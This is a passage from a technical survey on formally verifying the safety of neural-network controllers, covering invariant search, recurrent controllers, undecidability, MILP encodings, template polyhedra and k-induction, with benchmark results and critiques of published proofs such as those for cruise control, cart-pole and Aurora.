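| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 2 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 0.027 s |

For cruise control with exact sensors, following the sets for an average of 47 simulated seconds was enough to cover driving of any length. That is less than half of one 100-second training episode, although the sets cover all the starting states together and an episode covers only one. A tiny sensor error cut the number of proofs from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues take this to mean that few of the controllers stay safe under the error, but some of the rest may be safe and just too hard to verify in five minutes.

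### Controllers with memory

So far the controller has reacted only to the latest observation. A recurrent neural network also keeps a memory, a list of numbers h that it updates at every step:

(action, next h) = r(observation, h)

A controller with memory can estimate what a single observation leaves out, such as a speed when the sensors report only positions. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify loops with one or more such controllers. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for properties built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The environment may be non-deterministic, but the update, the network and the starting sets must all be piecewise linear, as they are for a ReLU network in a piecewise-linear environment.

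Nothing in the closure test has to change. The state of the closed loop becomes the pair (x, h), and an invariant is a set of such pairs. But memory gives approximation errors a place to accumulate. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. It adds to its memory z at every step:

next z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z), starting from z = 0.

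The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z always stays at 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The first can be as large as 1 and the second as small as 0, so the computed upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and the run never closes. With exact computation, z is still 0 after one step and the run closes immediately. Coarseness helped in the toy loop because it rounded away an endless series of tiny changes, but here it discards the connection between the two terms, which is the only thing that keeps z small.

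### What no program can decide

A program can always determine whether a property of such a loop holds over a fixed horizon. Hosseini and colleagues prove this by writing the steps as linear constraints, with some whole-number variables that record which ReLU units are on. Each further step adds a fixed number of constraints and variables, and a solver for mixed-integer linear programs can determine whether any finite system of this kind has a solution, though it may take a while. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, checking a bound on the lander's angle took at most 0.1 seconds for step 1 and between 396 and 553 seconds for step 10.

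Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) prove in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that the problem is undecidable without a horizon, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary loop of this kind and always finish with the right answer. Memory is not the cause, since they mention earlier work that had shown undecidability for networks without memory.

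No program can decide for every piecewise-linear loop whether it is ever unsafe, because such a loop can imitate a computer. A single number between 0 and 1 can store a string of binary digits of any length, such as 0.1011. Comparing the number with ½ reads the first digit. Doubling the number and dropping the whole part deletes that digit. Halving the number puts a 0 at the front, and halving it and adding ½ puts a 1 there. Two such numbers can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, and a third can hold the machine's internal state, so that one step of the loop carries out one step of the machine. If the unsafe set consists of the states in which the machine has halted, the loop is never unsafe exactly when the machine runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine.

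A program that checks 1 step, then 2, then 3 will eventually find the violation in any unsafe loop. If another program could eventually confirm every safe loop, we could run the two side by side and one of them would always answer, which contradicts the theorem. So every sound verifier for this class of loops fails to confirm some safe ones.

Some safe loops cannot be proved safe by any finite abstract model whose cells are given by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, however fine the grid. Suppose every safe loop had such a proof. A program could then confirm every safe loop by listing these models one after another and testing each, since each test is a finite problem in linear arithmetic. But no program can confirm every safe loop.

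The theorem concerns a single program that handles every loop, so it does not rule out a proof for a particular cruise controller. A verifier can also return a third answer, "unknown", and be right whenever it returns one of the other two. Hosseini and colleagues take this approach and limit the number of search steps.

### Growing from the start and shrinking from everywhere

The algorithm searches for an invariant from two directions. One search grows the set of reachable states from the starting set and applies the closure test. If this search finishes and the sets are exact, the result is the smallest invariant.

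The other search begins with the entire state space M₀ and computes the set M₁ of states reachable from it in one step, then the set M₂ reachable in two steps, and so on. As long as no step leaves the state space, each set lies inside the previous one. If some Mⱼ contains no unsafe state, then every run is safe from step j onwards, wherever it began. The growing search then only needs to check the first j steps from the real starting set.

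This can succeed where the growing search runs for ever. Take the toy loop from [0, 0.05] again, and suppose that walls on both sides of the road keep x between −3 and 3. Exact computation gives

[−3, 3], [−1.6, 1.6], [−0.9, 0.9].

The third interval is safe, so every run is safe from step 2 onwards. The growing search has already shown that the states lie in [0, 0.05] at step 0 and in [−0.1, 0.125] at step 1. This completes the proof after two steps, without any rounding.

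The shrinking search works only if the controller can recover from every state in the space within a fixed number of steps, which is a strong requirement. If a crashed car stays crashed, the crashed state is in every Mⱼ and the search never succeeds, however well the controller drives. The growing search does not have this problem, because it never visits crashed states that no run can reach.

In their earlier paper, Hosseini and Lomuscio start from the safe set instead and check that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. In the toy loop, one step takes the safe set [−1.5, 1.5] to [−0.85, 0.85], so this single check proves safety from any safe start. For cruise control the check would fail, because the safe set includes a car one metre behind the lead car and closing at 20 metres per second. No controller could prevent a crash from that state, even though a good controller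 would never reach it.

### Why a lasso cannot prove "always"

A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state. The environment can repeat the choices that led around the loop, so the path can continue forever. A lasso that never reaches the goal therefore disproves the claim that every run eventually reaches the goal.

A lasso can also prove safety, but only if the system has a single run, with one starting state and no disturbance. Once that run has safely returned to an earlier state, it can only repeat states it has already visited. In the toy loop, a run that starts at 0 with no wind stays at 0, which is a safe lasso. The same lasso exists if gusts can reach 1.1, but other runs then leave the road. The closure test covers every run because it follows sets that contain the states of all runs at once.

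Confusing paths with sets can also make a search report a lasso that does not exist. Hosseini and colleagues print a lasso search that reports one whenever the states possible after t steps overlap the states possible at an earlier step, but such an overlap does not guarantee that any run returns to an earlier state. If a counter starts anywhere in [0, 1] and rises by 1 at every step, the value 1 is possible at both step 0 and step 1, but no run ever returns to it. A sound search has to follow a single path and check that it returns to a state it has already visited. This flaw affects their results about "eventually" but not the search for invariants.

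### Three recurrent controllers for the cart and pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on CartPole with three recurrent controllers: one with a single layer of 16 units, one with a single layer of 32, and one with two layers of 16. The cart starts in the centre with the pole upright. They tried to prove that the pole's angle always stays below a bound (4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees) and that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre. They limited the search to 9 steps and 10,000 seconds. They replaced the trigonometric functions in the equations of the cart and pole with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs apply to that approximate model.

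The algorithm refuted all four bounds for the 16-unit controller in under three seconds each. It proved all four for the two-layer controller in 5 to 12 seconds each. The shrinking search proved the three tighter bounds, and the growing search proved the 18-degree bound. For the 32-unit controller, the growing search closed at step 3 for the 4.5-degree bound after 41 seconds, but the algorithm ran out of time on the 6-degree and 18-degree bounds.

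Those two time-outs do not count against the controller, since a pole that always stays below 4.5 degrees also stays below 6 and 18. They are still puzzling, because the growing search does not use the angle bound when it tests for closure, so it should have closed at step 3 for the looser bounds too. For the two-layer controller, the shrinking search succeeded at its first step for the three tighter bounds. Under the printed algorithm, that can happen only if every state in the state space already satisfies the property. But the paper describes the cart's position as ranging from −4.8 to 4.8, and the property allows only −1 to 1. Unless the software used a smaller state space or a different test, these proofs do not follow from the algorithm. The proof for the 32-unit controller does not have this problem, because it uses the ordinary closure test.

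## Computing one sound step through a neural network and its environment

The closure test needs a program that takes a set of states and returns a set containing every state the closed loop can reach in one step. For a learned controller, the program has to do four things:

1. Work out which observations the sensors can produce, including sensor error.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose for those observations.
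3. Apply the update function to the states and actions, and add the disturbance.
4. Enclose the result in a shape that a computer can store, such as a box.

Each operation may over-approximate the exact set by including extra states, because computing exact sets is intractable for non-linear systems with neural controllers (*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, 2025).

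### Why state and action need a joint bound

An obvious plan is to analyse the network first and then hand its range of actions to the update function. In the toy loop, the states in [−1, 1] lead to actions in exactly [−0.5, 0.5], and the wind lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Adding the three intervals gives

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [−1.6, 1.6].

This interval contains unsafe states, so the verifier raises a false alarm, even though the true next states lie in [−0.6, 0.6]. The bound on the action is exact. The error comes from the addition, which combines every state with every action and so loses the action's dependence on the state. The next state could reach 1.6 only if the controller chose u = 0.5 at x = 1, where it actually chooses −0.5.

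Substituting the controller's formula into the update before bounding anything gives next x = 0.5x + w and the correct interval [−0.6, 0.6]. A sensor error d of up to 0.05 changes the action to −0.5(x + d) and widens the interval only to [−0.625, 0.625]. However, a network with 128 hidden units is too complex to simplify by hand in this way.

Cutting the set into cells recovers some of the dependency between state and action. For a cell of width h, bounding the two separately overshoots by 0.5h at each end. With four cells of width 0.5, the combined result after one step is [−0.85, 0.85], which lies inside the starting set [−1, 1], so the state can never leave that set. With only two cells, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the result is [−1.1, 1.1]. This interval grows by another 0.1 at each end on every later step, and the analysis raises a false alarm at step 6.

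In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built a verifier that works cell by cell. One of their examples is the mountain car, a car in a valley that has to rock back and forth to get up the hill. Its controller has five hidden layers of 30 units and chooses between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. They divided the positions and velocities into 341,523 cells and used a network verifier to find which actions were possible in each. They found 344,127 combinations of cell and action, so over 99% of the cells allow only one action, and in those cells analyzing the network separately from the environment loses no precision.

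Estimating the possible actions from 100 random points per cell missed one action in one cell, which is enough to make a proof invalid. It also took 173 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for the fastest sound tool. The method's main weakness is the number of cells it needs. An aircraft collision avoidance system required 3.65 million cells, 32.8 million queries to the network verifier and 175 hours of processor time.

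Bacci and colleagues tried a version of separate analysis without a fine grid, and it failed on every controller they tested. It used the network alone to compute the range of each observation for which an action was possible, then allowed the action whenever every observation fell within its range. For example, a cruise controller might accelerate only when the gap in metres is at least five times the closing speed in metres per second. For gaps of 0 to 50 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 10 metres per second, every gap and every speed occurs in some state where the controller accelerates. The ranges therefore exclude nothing, and the analysis allows the car to accelerate even when it is 5 metres behind the lead car and closing at 10 metres per second.

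### Linear bounds

Bound propagation keeps the dependency by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of the original input, rather than between two numbers. Weighted sums need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU unit that is always on or always off over the set. If a unit's input z can have either sign, ranging from l < 0 to h > 0, we can use

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

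For the toy network on [−1, 1], both hidden units can be on or off. The action is u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), so an upper bound on u needs a lower bound on ReLU(x) and an upper bound on ReLU(−x):

- u ≤ −0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x)
- x + u ≤ 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5α)x ≤ 1 − 0.5α

With α = 1, x + u is at most 0.5 and, by symmetry, at least −0.5. Adding the wind gives exactly [−0.6, 0.6], without any cells. With α = 0, the result is the looser [−1.1, 1.1].

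The best α depends on what we want to bound. The upper bound on u has a maximum of 0.5 + 0.5α, which is lowest at α = 0. This slope gives the tightest range of actions but is the worst one for the closed loop. A verifier that tunes its bounds on the network alone can therefore end up with a poor slope, even if it passes on the linear functions instead of just the range.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the verifier the controller and the update function as one computation graph, a list of elementary operations and the connections between them. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds the graph's output as a linear function of the current state. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, it splits the set of states and tries again on each part, a procedure called branch and bound. The bounds get tighter as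 the parts get smaller, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

A verifier can also alternate between the network and the dynamics without losing the action's dependence on the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes one that first bounds the controller and then follows the continuous motion while the action stays constant. Both parts use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, so the action remains a function of the state.

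### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Bacci and colleagues use an exact description of the network instead. For a hidden unit with weighted sum s and output r, they introduce a variable d that must be 0 or 1, choose a large constant M, and require

- 0 ≤ r − s ≤ M·d
- 0 ≤ r ≤ M·(1 − d)

This is the big-M encoding. Take M = 100 and the weighted sums 18 and −3 from the toy network of Amir and colleagues. For s = 18, setting d = 0 gives r = 18, which satisfies both lines. Setting d = 1 forces r to be 0, but then r − s is −18, which the first line forbids. For s = −3, setting d = 0 would make r equal to −3, which the second line forbids, and d = 1 gives r = 0. So the only solutions are r = 18 and r = 0, exactly the values of the ReLU. (Here d = 1 means that the unit is off.)

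M must be at least as large as any value that can occur. If M were 10, s = 18 would have no solution, and the solver would silently discard every state that leads to it. This is the missing-arrow error again, and it could hide a crash. But an unnecessarily large M slows the solver down. Solvers usually begin by letting d be a fraction, which only guarantees r ≤ (s + M)/2. For s = 18, this gives r ≤ 59 with M = 100, but r ≤ 19 with M = 20. A looser bound means the solver has to try more cases with d fixed at 0 or 1.

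The other parts of the step become constraints too. If the controller picks the action with the largest output, a constraint requires the chosen action's output to be at least as large as each of the others. A tie allows both actions, which is sound. The disturbance and the sensor error are variables with upper and lower limits. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and a solver can maximise any linear quantity over it. For the toy loop on [−1, 1], maximising x + u + w gives 0.6, because the solver cannot combine x = 1 with an action that the network does not choose there.

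The encoding works only for piecewise-linear networks. *Closing the Loop* compares several verifiers on 12 benchmark problems, and the two that rely on this encoding could handle only four. Seven of the other eight controllers use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, which a finite set of on/off patterns cannot describe exactly. The eighth is a ReLU controller for an aeroplane with 12 state variables and 6 control outputs, and its encoding was too large for either verifier.

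One compromise is to encode some units exactly and approximate the rest. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that limits the complexity of the sets by replacing the graph of a ReLU with the triangle around it. The method scores each unit by the area of that triangle, −lh/2.

### Non-linear dynamics

For cruise control, the update is linear once we know the action, so it goes into the program unchanged. The cart and pole are harder because their accelerations depend on sines and cosines of the pole's angle. Bacci and colleagues replace the non-linear part with a lookup table. They divide the possible inputs into small boxes and use interval arithmetic to compute a range of outputs for each box. The solver then uses one whole-number variable per box to choose which row of the table applies.

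In a table for the sine function, for example, the row for angles between 0.1 and 0.2 radians would give a range of 0.0998 to 0.1987. The true value at 0.15 radians is 0.1494, but the program has to allow the whole range. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges but require more rows. The table for the cart and pole needs both the angle and the angular speed as inputs, so dividing each into 100 intervals would give 10,000 rows. Bacci and colleagues keep splitting the boxes until the output ranges are as narrow as they want.

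Sloping bounds are much tighter. Between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, the sine curve lies above the straight line joining its end points and below its tangent at 0.15. These two lines are never more than 0.0003 apart, while the table's row for this interval is about 0.1 wide. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* bounds each non-linear function above and below with linear pieces like these, and puts them in the same mixed-integer program as the network.

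### Template polyhedra

The exact set of next states can have a complicated shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one. A template is a fixed list of directions δ₁, δ₂, …, and for each direction the solver finds the largest value of δ·x over the next states x. If we write ρ(δ) for this maximum, the template polyhedron is

{x : δ·x ≤ ρ(δ) for every δ in the template}.

A rectangle is the special case in which each direction is a single variable with a plus or minus sign. An octagon also has directions for the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

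Suppose the lead car is between 40 and 50 metres along the road and the gap is between 10 and 12 metres. The following car is then between 28 and 40 metres along. A rectangle records only the two ranges of positions, so it allows both cars to be at 40 metres, which is a crash. An octagon also records the range of the gap, but it still records the positions, which is why it never closed on cruise control.

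A useful combination of variables can also come directly from the update equations. In the mountain car, the next position is p + v, and the next velocity is v plus small terms for the engine and gravity. Subtracting one from the other cancels v, so Julian and Kochenderfer bound this difference as well as the position and velocity. In a cell that is equally wide in both variables, the range for the difference is about a third as wide as the position and velocity bounds alone would allow.

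For cruise control, Bacci and colleagues chose eight directions by hand. These directions give upper and lower bounds on four quantities: the following car's acceleration, the lead car's speed, the difference between the two speeds, and the gap. The current values of these quantities are enough to compute their next values. The next gap is the old gap plus a tenth of a second times the speed difference, and the network reads only the gap and the following car's speed. The cars' positions matter only through the gap, so the template can drop them without losing any information about safety.

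### The first unbounded proofs for neural controllers

Bacci and colleagues introduced the first method for proving a neural controller safe over unlimited time. At each step, their method solves one mixed-integer program per direction for every combination of a polyhedron in the current set, an action and a case of the update function. The bouncing ball's update function, for example, has separate cases for falling and for hitting the ground. Each cruise control polyhedron takes up to 16 programs, eight for each action. If the network never chooses some action in a polyhedron, the constraints have no solution and that action produces no new polyhedron. Otherwise the number of polyhedra could double at every step.

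All the networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 units for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other problems. The earlier table of results gives the number of controllers that Bacci and colleagues proved safe. The next table shows how much computation those proofs required on a four-core computer. Its last two columns are averages over the successful proofs, and the number of polyhedra excludes redundant ones.

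| Problem | State variables | Polyhedra | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 2 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 2 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | 125 | 174 s |

The standard template shapes worked for the ball but failed on both of the other problems. The choice of template therefore mattered more than the number of variables, and it had to be made by a person who understood the problem. One template per problem was enough for all the controllers trained on it. The reward function made little difference to whether a controller was safe.

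The cruise control results cannot be for exactly the set-up the paper describes. In that set-up, the following car starts at 36 metres per second, 8 faster than the lead car, and between 30 and 50 metres behind it. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 8 seconds to match the lead car's speed, and the gap shrinks by 32 metres in that time. No controller could avoid a crash from 30 metres behind, so a sound verifier could not have proved any of the 22 controllers safe, yet the results list 20 as proved safe. The software presumably used a smaller starting set or stronger brakes.

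The cart-pole proofs have a different weakness. Their template, an octagon over the pole's angle and angular speed, leaves the cart's position and speed unbounded. Unlike the cruise controllers, these controllers observe the variables that their template omits. The network's inputs can therefore be arbitrarily large, and no finite M is large enough for all of them, although Bacci and colleagues say that they set M high enough not to constrain the system's states. Strictly speaking, the proofs cover only runs in which the cart stays within whatever range M allows.

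### How errors build up

An unbounded proof has to allow for small errors at every step. Suppose a verifier of the toy loop makes each interval too wide by e at both ends. The interval [−r, r] then becomes one with half-width 0.5r + 0.1 + e. Repeating this step brings the half-width towards 0.2 + 2e. The errors never add more than 2e to the half-width, because the controller halves the old errors along with the state at every step.

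If the controller did nothing and there were no wind, the half-width would instead grow by e at every step. With e = 0.01 and a start in [−1, 1], the interval would reach the unsafe set after 51 steps, even though the real state would never move. A controller that pulls the state firmly back is therefore easier to verify than one that only keeps it from drifting.

The shape of the set can cancel out this advantage. Suppose a loop has two state variables and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. An upright square becomes a tilted square of the same size, but the upright box needed to enclose it is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box at each step, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set after ten steps. Even if each step also shrinks the state by 20%, the boxes grow by 13% per step while the real states converge to the origin. This is called the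 wrapping effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes to it the rapidly compounding errors of methods that simply chain a network analysis and a dynamics analysis together. A regular octagon would avoid the problem in this example because its sides face the same eight directions after a 45-degree rotation.

Another remedy is to bound several steps at once. Two 45-degree turns make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself. A verifier that treats the two steps as one function therefore gets a box of the right size, while one that boxes the set after each step gets a box twice as wide. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* calls the step-by-step method concrete reachability and the combined method symbolic reachability. The combined method needs a copy of the network for every step, and the number of ReLU units that can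 be either on or off tends to grow with the number of steps, so verifiers can use it only over short stretches.

*Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses both methods. It first computes a box for every step, and when a box is too large to prove the property, it computes a tighter bound over all the steps up to that point. It can also split the states at an intermediate step rather than only at the start. When both ways of splitting used 96 pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set.

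CLIPPER can also split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, but it never did so on the benchmark problems. In a controller with 500 hidden units, only 7 could be either on or off in the first pass. Most of the error on these problems comes from approximating the dynamics, so a better network verifier alone would not help much.

### What current tools can handle

The next table shows some of the results *Closing the Loop* reports for CLIPPER and CORA, the strongest older tool in that comparison. The unicycle is a simple model of a car steering on a flat surface, and attitude control means controlling the rotation of a rigid body. All the models advance in discrete steps, and the properties all cover a fixed horizon.

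| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 units | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 units | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 50 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 | no proof | no proof |

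Eight of the 12 benchmark properties are true of the discrete models, and CLIPPER proved six of them. On the unicycle problem, an older tool that encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program needed 3,941 seconds, about 50 times as long as CLIPPER. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on this problem, probably because the reachable set rotates as the unicycle steers. CLIPPER stores sets as boxes aligned with the axes, while CORA uses zonotopes, which are polytopes whose sides can point in any direction.

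The 2026 ARCH competition used the original continuous-time models, on which results can differ. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. A second tool, CROWN-Reach, took almost an hour and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the starting range of each uncertain variable was made 100 times smaller. No tool solved the docking problem. CORA's sets grew explosively even though simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

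None of the networks in the competition has more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers. Most horizons are between 10 and 50 steps, except for a cart and pole that takes a new action every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA could verify it only after reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large. Shorter time steps seemed to help in the unbounded proofs of Bacci and colleagues, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six cart-pole controllers. Both can be true, because shorter steps mean more steps in a fixed 10-second horizon, whereas an unbounded proof can stop as soon as the sets close.

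Other recent experiments are similar in scale. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes polyhedra in chosen directions, much as Bacci and colleagues do, for a quadrotor model with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units. It tracks the polyhedra for 10 steps, or one second of flight.

Controllers that read camera images remain much harder to analyse. *Closing the Loop* includes a test on an emergency braking system in which a neural network generates the image that the camera would see. The state has only two variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and the dynamics are linear. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's developers proved 1,116 of these safe. A simple calculation of the stopping distance was enough for 1,105 of them,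 and analysis of the network was needed for only the other 11. The remaining 2,752 cells are still undecided.

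## Proof by k-induction

k-induction can prove that a loop is never unsafe without computing any reach sets. A solver searches for two kinds of short run, and if neither kind exists, runs of every length are safe.

### The two queries

We call the states outside the unsafe set B good. For a chosen k, the solver looks for states that satisfy one of these formulas:

- Base query: x₀ ∈ X₀ and x₀ → x₁ → … → xₖ₋₁ and (x₀ ∈ B or … or xₖ₋₁ ∈ B)
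- Step query: x₀ → x₁ → … → xₖ and x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∉ B and xₖ ∈ B

The base query is bounded model checking, and a solution to it is a violation near the start of a run. A solution to the step query is k good states in a row followed by a bad one. In the step query, x₀ can be any good state, whether or not a real run can reach it.

Suppose that neither query has a solution but some run does reach B. Let xₜ be the first bad state of that run.

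1. If t is less than k, the first k states of the run solve the base query.
2. If t is at least k, the k states before xₜ are all good, so xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ solve the step query.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so no run is ever unsafe.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction, the one-step check that proved the toy loop safe from any safe start. Raising k can only make the step query harder to satisfy, because the last k + 1 states of any solution for k + 1 are a solution for k. But a solution to the step query does not show whether the controller is safe, since x₀ may be unreachable. Amir and colleagues therefore alternate between the two queries, raising k by one whenever the base query has no solution but the step query has one. They stop when they find a violation or a proof, or run out of time.

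### Unreachable states and loops

In one system with five states, runs start at state 0 and alternate between 0 and 1. State 5 leads to state 6, which leads to a bad state that leads only back to itself, but no run reaches state 5. The base query never has a solution because 0 and 1 are both good.

| k | Solution to the step query | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 → bad | no proof |
| 2 | 5 → 6 → bad | no proof |
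| 3 | none, because nothing leads to 5 | safe for ever |

Ordinary induction would also work if we proved the stronger claim that the state is always 0 or 1, but somebody has to think of that claim. We can avoid needing it by using k-induction, though the query is longer.

If we add an arrow from 5 to itself, the step query has the solution 5 → 5 → 6 → bad at k = 3, and for any larger k the run can stay at 5 for more steps. The system is still safe, but k-induction cannot prove it for any k.

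Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) fix this in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* by requiring all the states in the step query to be different. The proof stays valid because it only needs to rule out the shortest run from a starting state to a bad one, and that run never repeats a state, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter. In the example, state 5 can now appear only once, so the step query again has no solution at k = 3. In *SAT-based verification*, Sheeran credits Stålmarck with inventing the basic method during someone else's talk on inductive proofs about circuits.

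With this condition, k-induction can prove that any safe finite system is safe. If there are g good states, no run can contain g + 1 different ones, so the proof succeeds at k = g + 1 or sooner. A proof often needs a much smaller k. Sheeran and colleagues compared optimised circuits with their specifications. For a 1,000-bit counter that cycles through 2,000 states, they needed only k = 3 and 44 seconds. Pipeline stages, which delay a circuit's output, made the proofs harder. An 11-bit counter with one, two and three stages needed k = 3, 7 and 11 and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds, respectively.

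*Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (TU Graz, 2026) uses a counter to show why the step query is useful. The counter rises from 0 to n, returns to 0 and starts again, and the goal is to prove that it never exceeds n. A search that follows runs from the start until a state repeats must go through every value up to n. Ordinary induction needs only one step, because the successor of any value up to n is also at most n.

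### Why infinite systems can defeat every k

A system with infinitely many states can have arbitrarily long chains of different good states that lead to a bad one. Cruise control has such chains even with the useless controller that always brakes. The following car may start far enough back to be safe, but the solver can still choose a state just before a crash, with the following car slightly faster than the lead car. One step earlier, the following car was another 0.1 metres per second faster and a little further back, and the same holds for every earlier step. These states are all good and all different, so the step query has a solution for every k.

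A speed limit would limit the length of the chain. If the following car can never exceed 50 metres per second, it can brake for about 220 steps before it slows to the lead car's 28 metres per second, so a proof needs a k of about 220. Adding the condition that the gap is longer than the distance the car needs to slow down would allow a proof with k = 1.

Requiring the states to be different also helps less when there is wind. Two states that differ by a millionth count as different, so the solver can often replace an exact loop with one that never quite repeats a state.

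### Chaining copies of the network

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, the bounded predecessor of Amir and colleagues' whiRL 2.0. Both tools pass their queries to Marabou, a verifier for single networks. Marabou takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and either finds an input for which both hold or proves that none exists.

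To ask about k steps, whiRL places k copies of the controller side by side and treats them as one large network. Extra constraints connect each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. For the toy loop at k = 2, the step query becomes

- u₀ = π(x₀) and u₁ = π(x₁)
- x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + w₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + w₁
- |x₀| ≤ 1.5, |x₁| ≤ 1.5 and |x₂| > 1.5, with |w₀| ≤ 0.1 and |w₁| ≤ 0.1.

Two copies of the controller have four ReLU units instead of two. If the definition of a bad state includes the controller's output, the last state also needs a copy, for k + 1 in total. As in the big-M encoding, everything has to be piecewise linear.

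In the worst case, the number of on/off patterns to check grows from 2ⁿ for one copy of a network with n units to 2ᵏⁿ for k copies. Aurora, the controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data, has 48 hidden units, so five copies have up to 2²⁴⁰ patterns. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked one Aurora property, each query took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 they had no answer after 24 hours. At this rate of growth, a cruise control proof with 220 copies is infeasible, whereas the closure test handled hundreds of steps by analysing them one at a time.

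Consecutive inputs to these controllers overlap, which saves some work. Aurora's input consists of three measurements for each of its last ten decisions, and nine of those ten entries carry over to the next step. Five chained copies of the controller therefore have 42 free input numbers instead of 150.

### Three controllers for computer systems

Eliyahu et al. and Amir et al. tested the same three systems: Aurora; Pensieve, which picks the resolution of the next four seconds of a video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computer cluster. In the table, "good connection" for Aurora means no packet loss and delays within 1% of the minimum. "Heavy loss" means at least twice as many packets leave the sender as arrive, while delays stay short.

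| System | Property | whiRL, bounded | whiRL 2.0, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Good connection: eventually change the rate | no violation up to k = 10 | not reported |
| Aurora | Good connection: eventually raise the rate | refuted at k = 2 | proved at k = 2, seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | refuted at k = 1 | not reported |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | no violation up to k = 8 | proved at k = 5, 4.5 hours |
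| Pensieve | Good connection: do not stay at the lowest resolution | refuted for k = 2 to 8 | not reported |
| Pensieve | Poor connection: avoid high resolution | no violation for k = 2 to 8 | proved at k = 1, 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Cluster full: wait | refuted at k = 1 | proved that it never waits, seconds |

Both Aurora proofs are liveness proofs. A congestion controller should work from any situation, so every state counts as a starting state. A safety property therefore holds only if no state is bad, which can be checked with one copy of the network. For liveness, Amir and colleagues instead search for k consecutive states in which the desired action never happens. If no such sequence exists, the action happens at least once in every k steps.

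Neither Aurora proof can be relied on. Eliyahu and colleagues had already refuted "eventually raise the rate" with a cycle in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection. With the same network and limits, that cycle is a solution to the query for which the later paper reports none. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, found a violation of the other property, "eventually lower the rate". They trace the mistaken proof to a wrongly encoded property and write that the developers of whiRL confirmed the mistake. Such an error is easy to miss in a proof, because a "no solution" result doesn't include a run to inspect.

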